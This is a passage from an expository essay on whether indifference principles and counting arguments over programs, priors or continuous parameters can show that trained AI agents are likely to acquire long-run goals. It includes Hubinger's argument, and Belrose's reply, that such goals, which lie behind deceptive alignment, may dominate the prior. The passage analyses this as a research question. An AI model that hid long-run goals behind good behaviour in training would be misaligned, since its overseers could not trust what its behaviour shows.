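Counting descriptions can give a different ratio from counting goals simply because a language has synonyms. Suppose all the W and B descriptions are the same length, but the language has two phrases for "over all time" and only one for "within this episode". The B goals then have 2/3 of the descriptions but make up 1/2 of the goals.

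Comments, which are text in a program that the computer ignores, have a larger effect. Valmari analyses languages in which the computer stops reading when it reaches the end of a program, so that anything may follow. In binary, a program of k bits has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ copies that are n bits long, each with different ignored text. If one program is ten bits shorter than another, it has 1,024 times as many n-bit copies. Valmari proves that, for any percentage below 100%, there is a length such that programs up to that length, together with their copies, make up at least that percentage of all the programs of any greater length.

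Suppose we write the serial number of each W goal in binary with every bit doubled, add 01 at the end, and then allow any ignored text. There are 2ᵈ⁻¹ numbers with d binary digits, and each has a share of the descriptions proportional to 1/2²ᵈ⁺². Together, the numbers with d digits therefore have a share of 1/2ᵈ. Half of all descriptions of W goals describe W1, and only about one in a trillion describes a goal with a serial number above a trillion. If we instead count each goal once, the share of goals with serial numbers above a trillion is 1 in the limit.

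Counting padded descriptions therefore doesn't treat the goals equally. In such a language each goal has a positive share and the shares add up to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution that gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions.

It isn't clear how far this applies to programming languages people use. We can pad a C++ program with a string of text it never uses, but Valmari shows that two unused strings allow more variations than one of the same total length, three allow more than two, and so on. (The calculation leaves out the special codes for characters such as quotation marks.) So the copies with a single string seem to make up a share of all programs that shrinks toward zero as programs get longer. Valmari couldn't determine whether the copies of a given C++ program keep a share above zero when we allow every kind of padding.

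Counting each goal once avoids padding, but in general nobody can carry out the count. Valmari recalls Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can always determine whether a program computes a given function. Our language is simple enough for us to tell that two descriptions of W1 have the same meaning, but we can't do this for all programs that score outcomes.

We also have to decide whether to count texts with syntax errors. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, point out that far more texts contain syntax errors than not. If we treat a text with an error as a program that does nothing, almost every program does nothing. Including such texts makes no difference for most purposes, but here it changes the ratio.

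### How many programs finish?

If a goal is a program that scores outcomes, a program that runs forever without giving a score doesn't express a goal. Any count of goals therefore depends on the share of programs that finish. Computer scientists have proved how this share behaves in several programming languages as programs get longer, and the results differ between languages.

*Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) compares two very simple programming languages. In the lambda calculus, programs (called terms) consist of variables, function definitions and applications of one term to another. Combinatory logic has no variables. Its programs, called combinators, are built by applying three basic operations, S, K and I, to one another. Each language can express anything the other can, and the usual translations between them preserve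 whether a program is certain to finish no matter what order we run its parts in.

David and colleagues measure the size of a lambda term by the number of function definitions and applications in it, and the size of a combinator by the number of applications. As n grows, the share of programs of size n that are certain to finish approaches 1 for lambda terms with no undefined variables and 0 for combinators.

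The result for combinatory logic holds because almost every large combinator contains any given small one. The small combinator S I I (S I I) turns back into itself when we run it. A program that contains it can run for ever, so almost no large program is certain to finish. In the lambda calculus, a typical large term begins with a long chain of nested function definitions, and its variables can refer to any of them. There are so many ways to choose these references that the share of terms containing a given self-contained piece, such as one that loops for ever, approaches zero as terms get larger.

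The two results are compatible because the translations don't preserve size. Translating a combinator into a lambda term multiplies its size by at most a constant, but the resulting terms are a vanishing share of all lambda terms. In the other direction, a term of size n can become a combinator of size around 3ⁿ. This difference is much larger than the invariance theorem allows between optimal languages, so the conflict might come from an inefficient translation.

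The answer can also change within the lambda calculus, depending on how size is measured. David and colleagues count variables as having size zero, and they asked what would happen with other measures. In *Combinatorics of λ-terms*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2016) give each variable a size that increases with the number of function definitions between it and the one it refers to. Variables then tend to refer to nearby definitions, and any given small term appears in almost every large one. This includes a small term that loops for ever, so the share of terms that are certain to finish approaches 0 instead of 1. Bendkowski and colleagues also include terms with undefined variables, but this doesn't explain the change. About 12.8% of large terms have no undefined variables, so the share that are certain to finish must approach 0 among these terms too.

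Some results still hold when we change the language. In *On the Likelihood of Normalisation in Combinatory Logic*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and Zaionc (2016) find that almost no combinator finishes in every order we could run it, even if we replace S, K and I with any other set of basic operations that can express every computation. They also find that a positive share of combinators built from S and K finish if we run them in a particular order, called normal order. This can happen because K keeps one part of a program and discards another, which might otherwise have run for ever. So even after choosing a language, we have to say what counts as finishing.

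### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that an algorithm can answer it for almost every program on one common type of Turing machine, a simple model of a computer.

Their machine has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell left or right at each step. The tape has a left end but no right end. A program has n states, and for each state and symbol it specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If n is large, a typical program doesn't return to an earlier state during its first few steps. Whenever a program enters a new state, half of the programs that have behaved the same way so far move left and half move right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, and a random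 walk on such a tape falls off the left end with probability 1.

As n grows, the share of programs that fall off the tape before halting or repeating a state approaches 1. The limiting share of programs that halt is therefore 1 if falling off counts as halting, and 0 if it doesn't.

The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions, because the head can't fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave that case open. They can show only that at least 1/e², or about 13.5%, of programs never halt. Of the (4(n + 1))²ⁿ programs with n states, (4n)²ⁿ contain no instruction to halt. The ratio is (n/(n + 1))²ⁿ, which approaches 1/e² as n grows. They call it unsatisfactory that the main result depends on the type of machine.

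Measuring programs in bits instead of states doesn't remove the dependence. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* compares ordinary universal machines, which can run every possible program, with self-delimiting ones, on which no halting program is the beginning of another. The share of programs of each length that halt approaches 0 on a self-delimiting machine, because these shares add up to at most 1, but it doesn't approach 0 on an ordinary universal machine.

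With an optimal language, the share of programs of at most n bits that halt has no limit as n grows, as Bienvenu and colleagues prove. If we know how many of these programs halt, we can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. Knowing this number therefore solves the halting problem for every program up to that length, and the number takes about n bits to specify. If a computable sequence of fractions came ever closer to the true share, even at only some lengths, we could specify the number at those lengths with fewer bits by giving a small correction to the fraction. So every computable sequence must stay some fixed distance away from the share, apart from finitely many lengths. Now take a computable sequence that sweeps back and forth between 0 and 1 in ever smaller steps. If the share converged to a limit, this sequence would keep coming arbitrarily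 close to the share, which is impossible.

By the same argument, the share stays away from both 0 and 1 in every optimal language, since a sequence of all zeros or all ones is computable. But how far away it stays depends on the language, as the trick of adding a bit to every program shows.

### A cap on length

One reply is to give up the limit and consider only descriptions of up to, say, a million symbols. There are then finitely many goals, so none of the objections to infinite lotteries applies. Every subset of the goals has a definite share of the total, and the principle of indifference gives each goal the same positive probability.

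The share still depends on the language. In the example with ten extra bits, the W goals make up more than 99.9% of the total under any cap that allows at least one of them. If we move the ten bits to the W descriptions, the B goals make up that share instead.

The share can also depend on the cap. Suppose each long-run goal contains two numbers separated by a special symbol, and its opening is ten symbols longer than that of a W goal. If the cap leaves room for s symbols after the opening of a W description, there are about (s − 13)/4,096 long-run goals for each W goal.

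| Symbols available after the W opening (s) | Share of W goals |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97.9% |
| 1,000 | 80.6% |
| 10,000 | 29.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The long-run goals are the majority only if the cap allows more than about 4,100 symbols. Their share approaches 1 as the cap grows, so someone who relied on the limit would be badly wrong about the goals that fit on a page.

A computer's memory limits the number of possible parameter settings for a neural network, which might seem to provide a cap that nobody has to choose. But many settings can express the same goal, just as programs that differ only in their comments do the same thing. We can't tell from the memory limit how many settings produce W goals.

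## Random bits and the weights they give to programs

If a language lets ignored text follow a program, each extra bit in the program halves its share of the descriptions. We can get the same weights without taking a limit over lengths if we make the text endless and choose each bit by flipping a fair coin. This is the standard way to put an ordinary probability distribution on programs. Some people who use it to reason about AI goals consider it a form of indifference.

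### The coin-toss measure

Suppose we toss a fair coin forever and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin-toss measure gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to the set of infinite strings that begin with a given n bits. For example, the set of strings that begin with 011 has probability 1/8. A standard theorem extends these values to a very wide class of sets of strings in exactly one countably additive way.

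Each infinite string of random bits has probability 0. The first n bits match those of a given string with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the whole string has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ for every n. This doesn't contradict the total probability being 1, because the strings, like the numbers between 0 and 1, are uncountable.

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time also gives every string probability 0, but the coin-toss measure passes stricter tests of uniformity:

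- All segments of the same length have the same probability.
- If we choose some positions and swap 0 and 1 there in every string, no probabilities change. Swaps like this can turn any string into any other, so the measure doesn't favour any string.
- If we learn how a string begins, the remaining bits are still independent fair tosses.

We can also put "0." in front of each string and read it as a binary fraction. The strings that begin with 011 are then the numbers from 3/8 to 1/2, an interval of length 1/8. The measure becomes the uniform distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1.

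The set of finite programs is countably infinite, so it has no uniform distribution. Adding endless zeros to each program makes it an infinite string, but there are still only countably many such strings, so their total probability is 0 when the bits are random. To give a program a positive weight, we have to treat it as the beginning of an infinite string.

### How a program gets its weight

Suppose a machine reads bits from a tape, one at a time, until it has read a complete program, and then runs that program.

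1. We fill the tape with coin tosses.
2. The machine reads a particular program of n bits exactly when the first n tosses spell out that program. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ.
3. The machine never reads the later bits, so they make no difference.
4. No program is the beginning of another, because the machine would have stopped at the shorter one. Reading one program therefore excludes reading any other.
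5. By countable additivity, the probability that the machine reads some program is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs, where n is each program's length. This sum can't exceed 1.

The fourth step is essential because it keeps the total weight finite. If every finite bit string were a program, the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would add 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the total, so the total would be infinite.

The codes 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on meet this condition, since each ends at its first 0. If we assign them to W1, B1, W2, B2 and so on, the goals get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These are the unequal weights from the first example of a distribution over infinitely many goals, and the B goals together again have a weight of 1/3. All the weights add up to 1 because the machine fails to find a program only if every toss is heads, which has probability 0.

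The total falls short of 1 if some of the tosses don't lead to a goal. Suppose the program 10 runs forever without producing a goal. Its weight of 1/4 is lost, and the other weights add up to 3/4. We could divide each of them by 3/4 to bring the total back to 1. The B goals would then have 1/9 of the probability, because the lost weight belonged to B1.

Some of the programs run by a machine that can run every possible program never produce any output, and no algorithm can identify all of them. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) calls the resulting probabilities a semimeasure, or "defective" probability measure, in which the probability of a segment x can exceed the sum of the probabilities of x0 and x1. The difference is the probability that the machine prints x and then nothing more.

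### The universal prior

A universal machine can imitate any other machine if we put a suitable interpreter at the start of its program. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* defines the universal prior of a string x as the probability that such a machine's output begins with x when its input is fair coin tosses. As a formula,

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾ over the shortest inputs p that make the machine print x,

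where "shortest" means that no beginning of p is already enough. The machine may go on reading and printing after that, but it can't erase what it has printed. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in 1964 as a starting point for predicting any sequence of data, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous.

Although the input is uniform, the output is far from uniform. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) compares a machine that copies its input with one that prints zeros whatever its input is. The first prints n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ and the second with probability 1. If a universal machine needs 20 bits to imitate the second, it prints a thousand zeros with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the copying machine.

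To apply the prior to goals, we let the machine print descriptions of goals. A goal's weight is then the total weight of all the programs that print a description of it. Unlike natural density and limiting ratios, this gives a definite weight to every set of goals, and we don't have to decide what order to list the goals in.

### The exchange between Hubinger and Belrose

In 2024 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Nora Belrose, who co-wrote AI Optimists' reply to Carlsmith, disagreed about whether these weights express indifference. The reply argued that counting the functions a neural network could learn would wrongly lead us to expect it to memorise its training data and fail on anything new. Hubinger answered in a comment that we should count infinite bitstrings instead.

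The objection to counting functions is sound. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We observe that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. These observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible output for the input 0. If we weight the functions equally, each of those outputs still has probability 1/19, so we have learned nothing from the data about new inputs.

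Hubinger compares a program that needs n bits with programs that need 2n bits of core logic and m more bits to specify what they do on unseen inputs. If we count finite programs, there is one of the first kind and 2ᵐ of the second. With n = 10 and m = 50, the longer programs outnumber the short one by about a quadrillion to one. But if the programs are read from a tape of coin tosses, the short one has weight 2⁻¹⁰ and all the longer ones together have 2⁻²⁰, so the short program is 1,024 times as probable as the rest combined. This is because it uses only the first 10 bits of the tape, and the next 60, which a longer program would also use, can have any values.

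Hubinger then applies this to deception. Suppose the simplest goal that the trainers would want takes *a* bits to describe. A long-run goal takes *l* bits to say that it is long-run and *b* more to say which goal it is. Even if the trainers' goal is simpler than any particular long-run goal (*l* + *b* > *a*), the long-run goals can have more weight together, because they include everything that begins with the right *l* bits. With *l* = 10, *a* = 15 and *b* = 20, each long-run goal has weight 2⁻³⁰, but together they have weight 2⁻¹⁰, which is 32 times the trainers' goal's weight of 2⁻¹⁵.

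This calculation assumes that almost every continuation of the l bits describes a workable goal. If only a thousandth of them by weight did, the trainers' goal would be more probable. Hubinger also grants that one could dispute the assumption that l is less than a.

The variety of long-run goals matters less here than in an ordinary count. Suppose the B goals share an opening of l bits, followed by a coin number in the code 0, 10, 110 and so on. The weights of the numbers add up to 1, so the B goals have a total weight of 2⁻ˡ. If we add a second number in the same code for the year in which the agent stops caring about coins, the total is still 2⁻ˡ, but it is divided among more goals. The total depends only on the length of the opening, whereas in the unweighted count an extra number could raise the share of the long-run goals to 1.

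Belrose objected that no normalised measure can give every infinite bitstring equal probability, and that Hubinger was really using a measure that gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Belrose said this is "definitely not an indifference principle", because it makes substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger replied that the indifference applies to each bit, since 0 and 1 are equally probable whenever the machine reads a new one, and that the exponential weights follow from this. Belrose knew the derivation but still thought "indifference" was the wrong word, and added that the dispute might be about terminology.

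Part of it is about mathematics, and depends on what has the probability.

| What we give probabilities to | Can all of them be equally probable? | Probability from fair tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite strings | Yes, if each has probability 0 | 0 for each |
| Segments of n bits, for a fixed n | Yes | 2⁻ⁿ for each |
| Finite programs | No | 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits |

Taken literally, Belrose's first claim is false, because the coin-toss measure is normalised and gives every infinite string the same probability, 0. The claim is true if the probability must be positive, and it is true of finite programs under the standard axioms. Hubinger is right that the weights on programs follow from fair tosses, but this doesn't make the programs equally probable.

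Short programs get more weight because random bits are less likely to begin with a given long segment than with a given short one. Belrose instead blamed this bias on the requirement that programs halt, which no algorithm can check, but the codes 0, 10, 110 and so on have the same bias even if every program halts and the codes are easy to check. The halting problem explains why the weights on a universal machine add up to less than 1 and why they can't be computed exactly.

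We still have to explain why we should be indifferent between the two values of a bit. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the codes have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the B goals' total rises from 1/3 to 9/19, or about 47%. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the universal priors can be defined without fair coins. Any computable measure that gives each infinite string probability 0 produces the same collection of priors across all the suitable universal machines, so a prior that comes from a fair coin on one machine also comes from a biased coin on another.

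Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that any distribution can look like a preference for short descriptions if we give the more probable items shorter codes. Someone who thinks B1 has probability 1/2 and W1 has probability 1/1,024 can give B1 a code of one bit and W1 a code of ten. Fair coin tosses then produce those codes with the same probabilities. So we can learn little about the goals from treating the bits as equally likely until we have a reason for choosing the machine. Hubinger accepts that the choice of machine is in question, and suggests choosing one whose prior comes as close as possible to how machine learning generalises. Choosing a machine this way involves a claim about machine learning, which Belrose disputes.

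### Changing the machine

Two universal machines can't disagree without limit about every string. If machine U needs an interpreter of c bits to imitate machine V, then

M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_V(x) for every x,

because U imitates V whenever the first c tosses happen to spell out the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, perhaps with a different c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, which is to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all of them.

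Few claims about the share of long-run goals would satisfy that rule. Suppose V gives the B goals and the W goals half the weight each, and U needs only ten bits to imitate V. The inequality then allows the B goals' share on U to be anything from 1/2,048 to 2,047/2,048 (if we ignore any lost probability). With a longer interpreter the factor can be enormous, as it was for counts of descriptions, and we can be sure only that neither share is 0.

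There is also no limit on c. It is fixed for any two given machines, but Sterkenburg notes that if we choose the machines to suit a given string, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related result, that universal priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over the strings of any one length.

If we average the priors of all the universal machines, the result depends on the weight we give each machine, and we can't weight them equally because there are countably infinitely many. Young uses such an average for a different purpose, to model how a system learns from a whole dataset rather than a single sequence. The model gives every universal machine a positive weight and mixes their priors. Young proves that any such mixture is itself the universal prior of some universal machine, so averaging gives us another prior from the same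 collection.

### Convergence and approximation

The usual reply is that data make up for a poor choice of machine. The probabilities that two universal priors give to any finite string differ by at most a constant factor. Under either prior, their predictions converge with probability 1 as the observed sequence grows, although Sterkenburg points out that for any two such predictors there are still sequences on which they never converge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine therefore matters only for short sequences, and that we can reduce even this problem by putting everything we already know in front of the data. It concedes that nobody has found an agreed definition of a "natural" machine.

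The reply is less helpful when we want to infer a goal from behaviour in training. Suppose a machine gives W1 ten times the weight of B1, and both goals would produce the same behaviour throughout training. By Bayes' theorem, both weights change by the same factor, so W1 is still ten times as probable after a billion observations. All the priors could give the same predictions for the next action in training and still give different probabilities to the goals behind it. Data can change the ratio only if the two goals produce observably different behaviour.

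Another problem is that no algorithm can compute a universal prior, though its defenders reply that we can approximate it. We run all the programs side by side for longer and longer, and add each program's weight to the total for the string it prints. Each total approaches the string's true weight from below, but we never know how large the remaining gap is. The conditional probabilities that we need for predictions are even harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such weights and later estimates can be worse than earlier ones.

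The philosopher Sven Neth argues that the reply about data and the reply about approximation can't both work. The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Take any predictor that we can actually compute and build a sequence against it:

1. Start with a 0.
2. Compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1.
3. If it is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise write a 0.
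4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for ever.

A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But after the first bit, the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. It therefore gives the whole sequence probability 0 and never learns the pattern. A universal prior gives every computable sequence positive probability, so no computable approximation can keep this property.

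Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then their predictions are not guaranteed to converge. The coin-toss measure is an extreme example. Used to predict data directly, it gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 0, even after a million zeros. It then disagrees with a predictor that is certain of zeros just as much as it did at the start.

Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff's method face a dilemma. If they rely on convergence, they need a prior that nobody can compute, so it can't guide a scientist or an AI system. If they use computable approximations, the choice of machine or approximation may matter forever. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences could restore convergence, but this would rule out some computable patterns before we see any data, which the method was meant to avoid.

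One could answer that the approximations are only tools for reporting one's real beliefs, which follow the uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such beliefs. Sterkenburg concludes more broadly from Putnam's argument that there can be no universal prediction method, because no method can be both computable and able to learn every computable pattern.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal is uncomputable and offer a different defence of the choice of machine. They give a universal machine access to all the information an observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. A program is then short if it is easy to specify using that information. For someone who knows where to find a copy of the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" specify all of it. The machine can also look up a better programming language if one is available, so the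 initial choice of machine matters much less.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do much better on some data only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks. This guarantee is about prediction and holds up to a constant that depends on the original machine. It doesn't determine how to divide the weight between W1 and B1 if both predict the same behaviour in training. Two observers with different information could also give different weights to the same goals, which Ebtekar and colleagues accept, since they don't think simplicity is absolute.

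## Uniformity over continuous goals depends on the coordinates

An agent's goal could fall between the W goals, which concern only the current episode, and the B goals, which concern all time. Suppose an agent gives weight w to gold coins gathered during the episode and weight 1 − w to coins gathered later. Every w from 0 to 1 is a different goal, so this goal space is continuous. Because w is bounded, it has a countably additive uniform distribution. But if we label the same goals with different numbers, a uniform distribution over the new numbers can give the same set of goals a different probability.

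### Different labels for the same goals

If w is uniform, there is a 0.10 probability that it is below 0.1, which would give the long run more than 90% of the weight.

We could instead label the goals by √w, which also runs from 0 to 1. A uniform distribution over √w gives a probability of about 0.32 that w is below 0.1, because w is below 0.1 when √w is below about 0.316.

We can also label each goal with an angle, by drawing the goal as an arrow of length one that reaches √w to the right and √(1 − w) upwards. If t is the arrow's angle above the horizontal, then w = cos² t, and t runs from 0 to 90 degrees. The weight w is below 0.1 when t is above 71.6 degrees, which is 18.4 of the 90 degrees, so a uniform distribution over t gives this a probability of about 0.20.

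If we make wᵏ uniform for some positive number k, the probability is 0.1ᵏ. We can get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing k.

| Coordinate with a uniform distribution | Probability that w is below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| w³ | 0.001 |
| w | 0.10 |
| t, where w = cos² t | 0.20 |
| √w | 0.32 |
| the hundredth root of w | 0.98 |

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point with a factory that produces cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Schwarz uses this example in *Simplicity and indifference* to ask how probable it is that the next cube's side is at most 1 cm. The answer is 1/2 if we treat equal ranges of length as equally probable, but 1/8 if we do the same for volume, because a 1 cm cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2 cm cube.

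Joseph Bertrand posed the classic problem in 1888. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and choose a chord at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if the angle between the chord and the circle is uniform, 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, which it interprets as requiring only that rotating the circle makes no difference.

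Norton (2019), in *Uncountable Problems*, uses a relabelling that works the same way in both directions to answer the objection that w is a simple label and the others are contrived. Let v = √(1 − w²). Then w = √(1 − v²), so any purely mathematical argument for preferring w has a matching argument for v. Yet if v is uniform, the probability that w is below 0.1 is only about 0.005. We can still prefer w because of what it stands for, but that reason comes from outside the mathematics.

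### The change-of-variables formula

A probability density gives the probability per unit of length. If w has density p(w), a very short interval of length dw around w has a probability of about p(w) dw. Suppose u is another coordinate for the same goals, with density q(u). The short interval has length du in this coordinate, but it contains the same goals, so it must have the same probability. If we ignore the signs of dw and du, then q(u) du = p(w) dw, which gives the change-of-variables formula:

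q(u) = p(w) × |dw/du|.

The factor |dw/du| is the rate at which w changes as u changes. Where a small step in u covers a large range of w, the density per unit of u is high.

Suppose √w is uniform. Its density is 1, so the density of w is the rate at which √w changes with w:

p(w) = 1/(2√w).

If √w is uniform between 0 and 1, the density of w is 1/(2√w), which is 5 at w = 0.01, 1 at w = 0.25 and 0.5 at w = 1. This concentrates probability near w = 0, where the agent cares almost entirely about the long run. If t is uniform instead, the density of w is 1/(π√(w(1 − w))), which is high near both 0 and 1.

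A flat density over w stays flat in a new coordinate only if that coordinate changes at a constant rate with w, as Fahrenheit does with Celsius. Norton notes that if the new coordinate must also run from 0 to 1, the only options are w itself and 1 − w.

The choice of coordinates usually matters more when it takes more numbers to describe a goal. Suppose an agent has ten separate concerns, each with an independent strength from 0 to 1. The probability that all ten strengths are below 0.1 is one in ten billion if the strengths are uniformly distributed, and one in 100,000 if their square roots are. With several coordinates, the change-of-variables formula uses the factor by which the change enlarges or shrinks a small volume. Here that factor is the product of ten factors, one for each concern, so small differences in each coordinate multiply.

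### Spaces without a finite volume

Whether a goal space is bounded can also depend on the coordinates. We could describe the agent's goal by the ratio of its two weights, r = (1 − w)/w, which is the number of episode coins the agent would give up for one later coin. r is 1 when w is 0.5 and 9 when w is 0.1, and it grows without limit as w approaches 0.

No countably additive distribution is uniform over r, because we can cut the range of r into countably many intervals of length one, as we did with the whole number line.

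The same argument applies to a goal that consists of two unbounded numbers, which we can represent as a point on an infinite plane. Norton divides such a plane into square tiles of equal size. There are countably many tiles, so a fair choice among them is an infinite lottery. We can rearrange the tiles so that those from one quarter of the plane fill half of it and the rest fill the other half. No tile changes size, but the share of the plane covered by the tiles from that quarter seems to double. Norton concludes that we can't use area to decide which of two infinite regions is more probable if each leaves out an infinite area.

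### Improper distributions

Statisticians often use a flat weighting over an infinite range anyway, even though its total is infinite and we can't scale it to one. Such a weighting is called an improper distribution. Improper distributions are useful in some problems because new evidence can make the total finite. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (Lindqvist and Taraldsen, 2017) sets out a theory of them that keeps countable additivity.

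Let θ be the natural logarithm of r. θ can be any real number, and it is positive when the long run gets more weight than the episode. Suppose we start with a constant weight c for every θ, then measure θ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 and get x = 2.

1. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting weight of each θ by the density of the measurement if θ is the true value. We write this density as f(x | θ), so the product is c × f(x | θ).
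2. The normal curve falls off so quickly on both sides of 2 that these products have a finite total, which is c.
3. We divide by the total, and c cancels.

The result is an ordinary normal distribution centred on 2, and the probability that θ is positive is about 98%. The result would be the same whether the starting weight was one or a million.

Lindqvist and Taraldsen require the total in the second step to be finite and above zero. Suppose a goal contains two unbounded numbers, θ1 and θ2, and we can measure only their sum. If we give all pairs the same weight, the total is still infinite after the measurement, because each possible sum comes from an infinite line of pairs, so we don't get a probability distribution over the pairs. This could happen if behaviour in training revealed only one combination of the numbers in a goal.

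A finite total doesn't guarantee a sensible result. *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) discusses an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, in which θ is a positive whole number. We observe 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down (or 1 if θ = 1), each with probability 1/3. If we see 12, θ could be 6, 24 or 25. Equal starting weights give these values equal probabilities, so the probability that θ is 24 or 25 is 2/3. But if we always guess that θ is one of the two larger values, we are right only when we see half of θ, which has probability 1/3 whatever θ is. For this reason, *The formal definition of reference priors* accepts an improper distribution only if its results are a suitable limit of results from ordinary distributions.

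### Ratios of infinite volumes

A counting argument has to compare the long-run goals with the others before we have any evidence about the agent. With constant weight over θ, the positive and negative values each have infinite total weight, so their ratio is undefined.

Symmetry doesn't settle the ratio, because the line looks the same on both sides of 1,000 as it does on both sides of 0. If the ratio were 1 at both points, the values above 0 and the values above 1,000 would each have half the weight, leaving none for the values in between. Finite additivity allows this, but it also allows infinitely many other ratios.

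Evidence doesn't always remove the effect of an arbitrary constant weight. Suppose we have two families of goals, one for the episode and one for the long run, and each goal contains a number that can take any value. We give the first family a constant weight c1 and the second a constant weight c2. If the evidence fits both families equally well, the ratio of their weights afterwards is still c1/c2. The constant cancelled when we compared values within one family, but these two constants are unrelated and don't cancel. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) therefore accepts improper distributions for estimating a number within a model, but not for comparing models. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) describes a "ban on improper priors" in hypothesis tests for the same reason, and *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) points out that adjusting the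 constants can make either hypothesis win.

Using a very wide ordinary distribution avoids the constants, but it can give the opposite answer to the one a counting argument leads us to expect. Suppose one goal has θ = 0, and we give it a probability of 1/2. We spread the other 1/2 over the alternatives using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation n. We again measure θ, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and get 2.

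| How we weight the alternatives | Probability of the specific goal after the measurement |
|---|---|
| Constant weight of 1 for each unit of θ, relative to 1 for the specific goal | 5% |
| Normal distribution with n = 10 | 58% |
| Normal distribution with n = 1,000 | 99% |

As n grows, the normal distribution looks more like a constant weight, but the probability of the specific goal approaches 1. Lindqvist and Taraldsen explain this, the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, with a result by Bioche and Druilhet. A wider distribution leaves less probability near θ = 2, where the alternatives would fit the measurement, so the evidence increasingly favours the specific goal. If we scale the weights up to keep the density of the alternatives constant, the weight of the specific goal grows without limit.

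If we fix the total probability of the alternatives in advance, widening their range can make the specific goal more probable. If we instead let their total weight grow with the range, it eventually becomes much larger than the weight of the specific goal. The width of the range doesn't determine which approach we should use.

### Limits over growing regions

Another response is to measure shares within a finite region and let the region grow until it covers the whole space. This is the continuous version of a limiting ratio, but the answer depends on how the region grows.

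Suppose a goal consists of two numbers. The first, x, measures how strongly the agent likes or dislikes some outcome in the episode, and the second, y, does the same for an outcome in the long run. Either can be any positive or negative number. The agent cares more about the long run when |y| is greater than |x|. What share of the (x, y) plane meets this condition?

We start with squares centred on the point (0, 0). The diagonals divide each square into four equal triangles, and |y| exceeds |x| in the top and bottom ones. The share of the area where |y| exceeds |x| is therefore 1/2 for every square, and the limit is also 1/2.

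Now take rectangles ten times as tall as they are wide. In the upper right quarter of such a rectangle, x runs from 0 to a and y from 0 to 10a, for an area of 10a². The part where y is less than x is a triangle of area a²/2, or 5% of the quarter. The other quarters are mirror images, so |y| exceeds |x| in 95% of the rectangle. This is true for every a, so the limit is 0.95.

Both the squares and the rectangles eventually cover every point of the plane. If we turn the rectangles on their sides, the limit is 0.05, and if their height is the square of their width, the limit is 1. We can't avoid the choice by always using squares, because a change of units can turn squares into rectangles. If we measure y in units ten times as large, a square in the new units is one of the tall rectangles in the old ones.

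In one dimension, the choice of coordinate can have the same effect. Suppose we want the probability that w is below 0.1, or equivalently that r is above 9.

- If r is uniform from 0 to M, the probability is 1 − 9/M, which approaches 1 as M grows.
- If 1/r is uniform from 0 to M, the probability is 1/(9M), which approaches 0.
- If the logarithm of r is uniform from −M to M, the probability approaches 1/2.

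*Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (2012) blames a choice of this kind for the cosmologists' disagreement about whether inflation was probable.

### Can symmetry single out the coordinates?

Jaynes, who thought the chance of an even number depends on the limiting process, believed that Bertrand's problem does have one right answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagines tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't mention the circle's size or position, or the direction from which we look at it. If it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these. Jaynes requires the same probabilities whenever we have the same knowledge, and this narrows down the distribution in three steps:

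1. Since the viewing direction makes no difference, only the distance of a chord's midpoint from the centre can matter.
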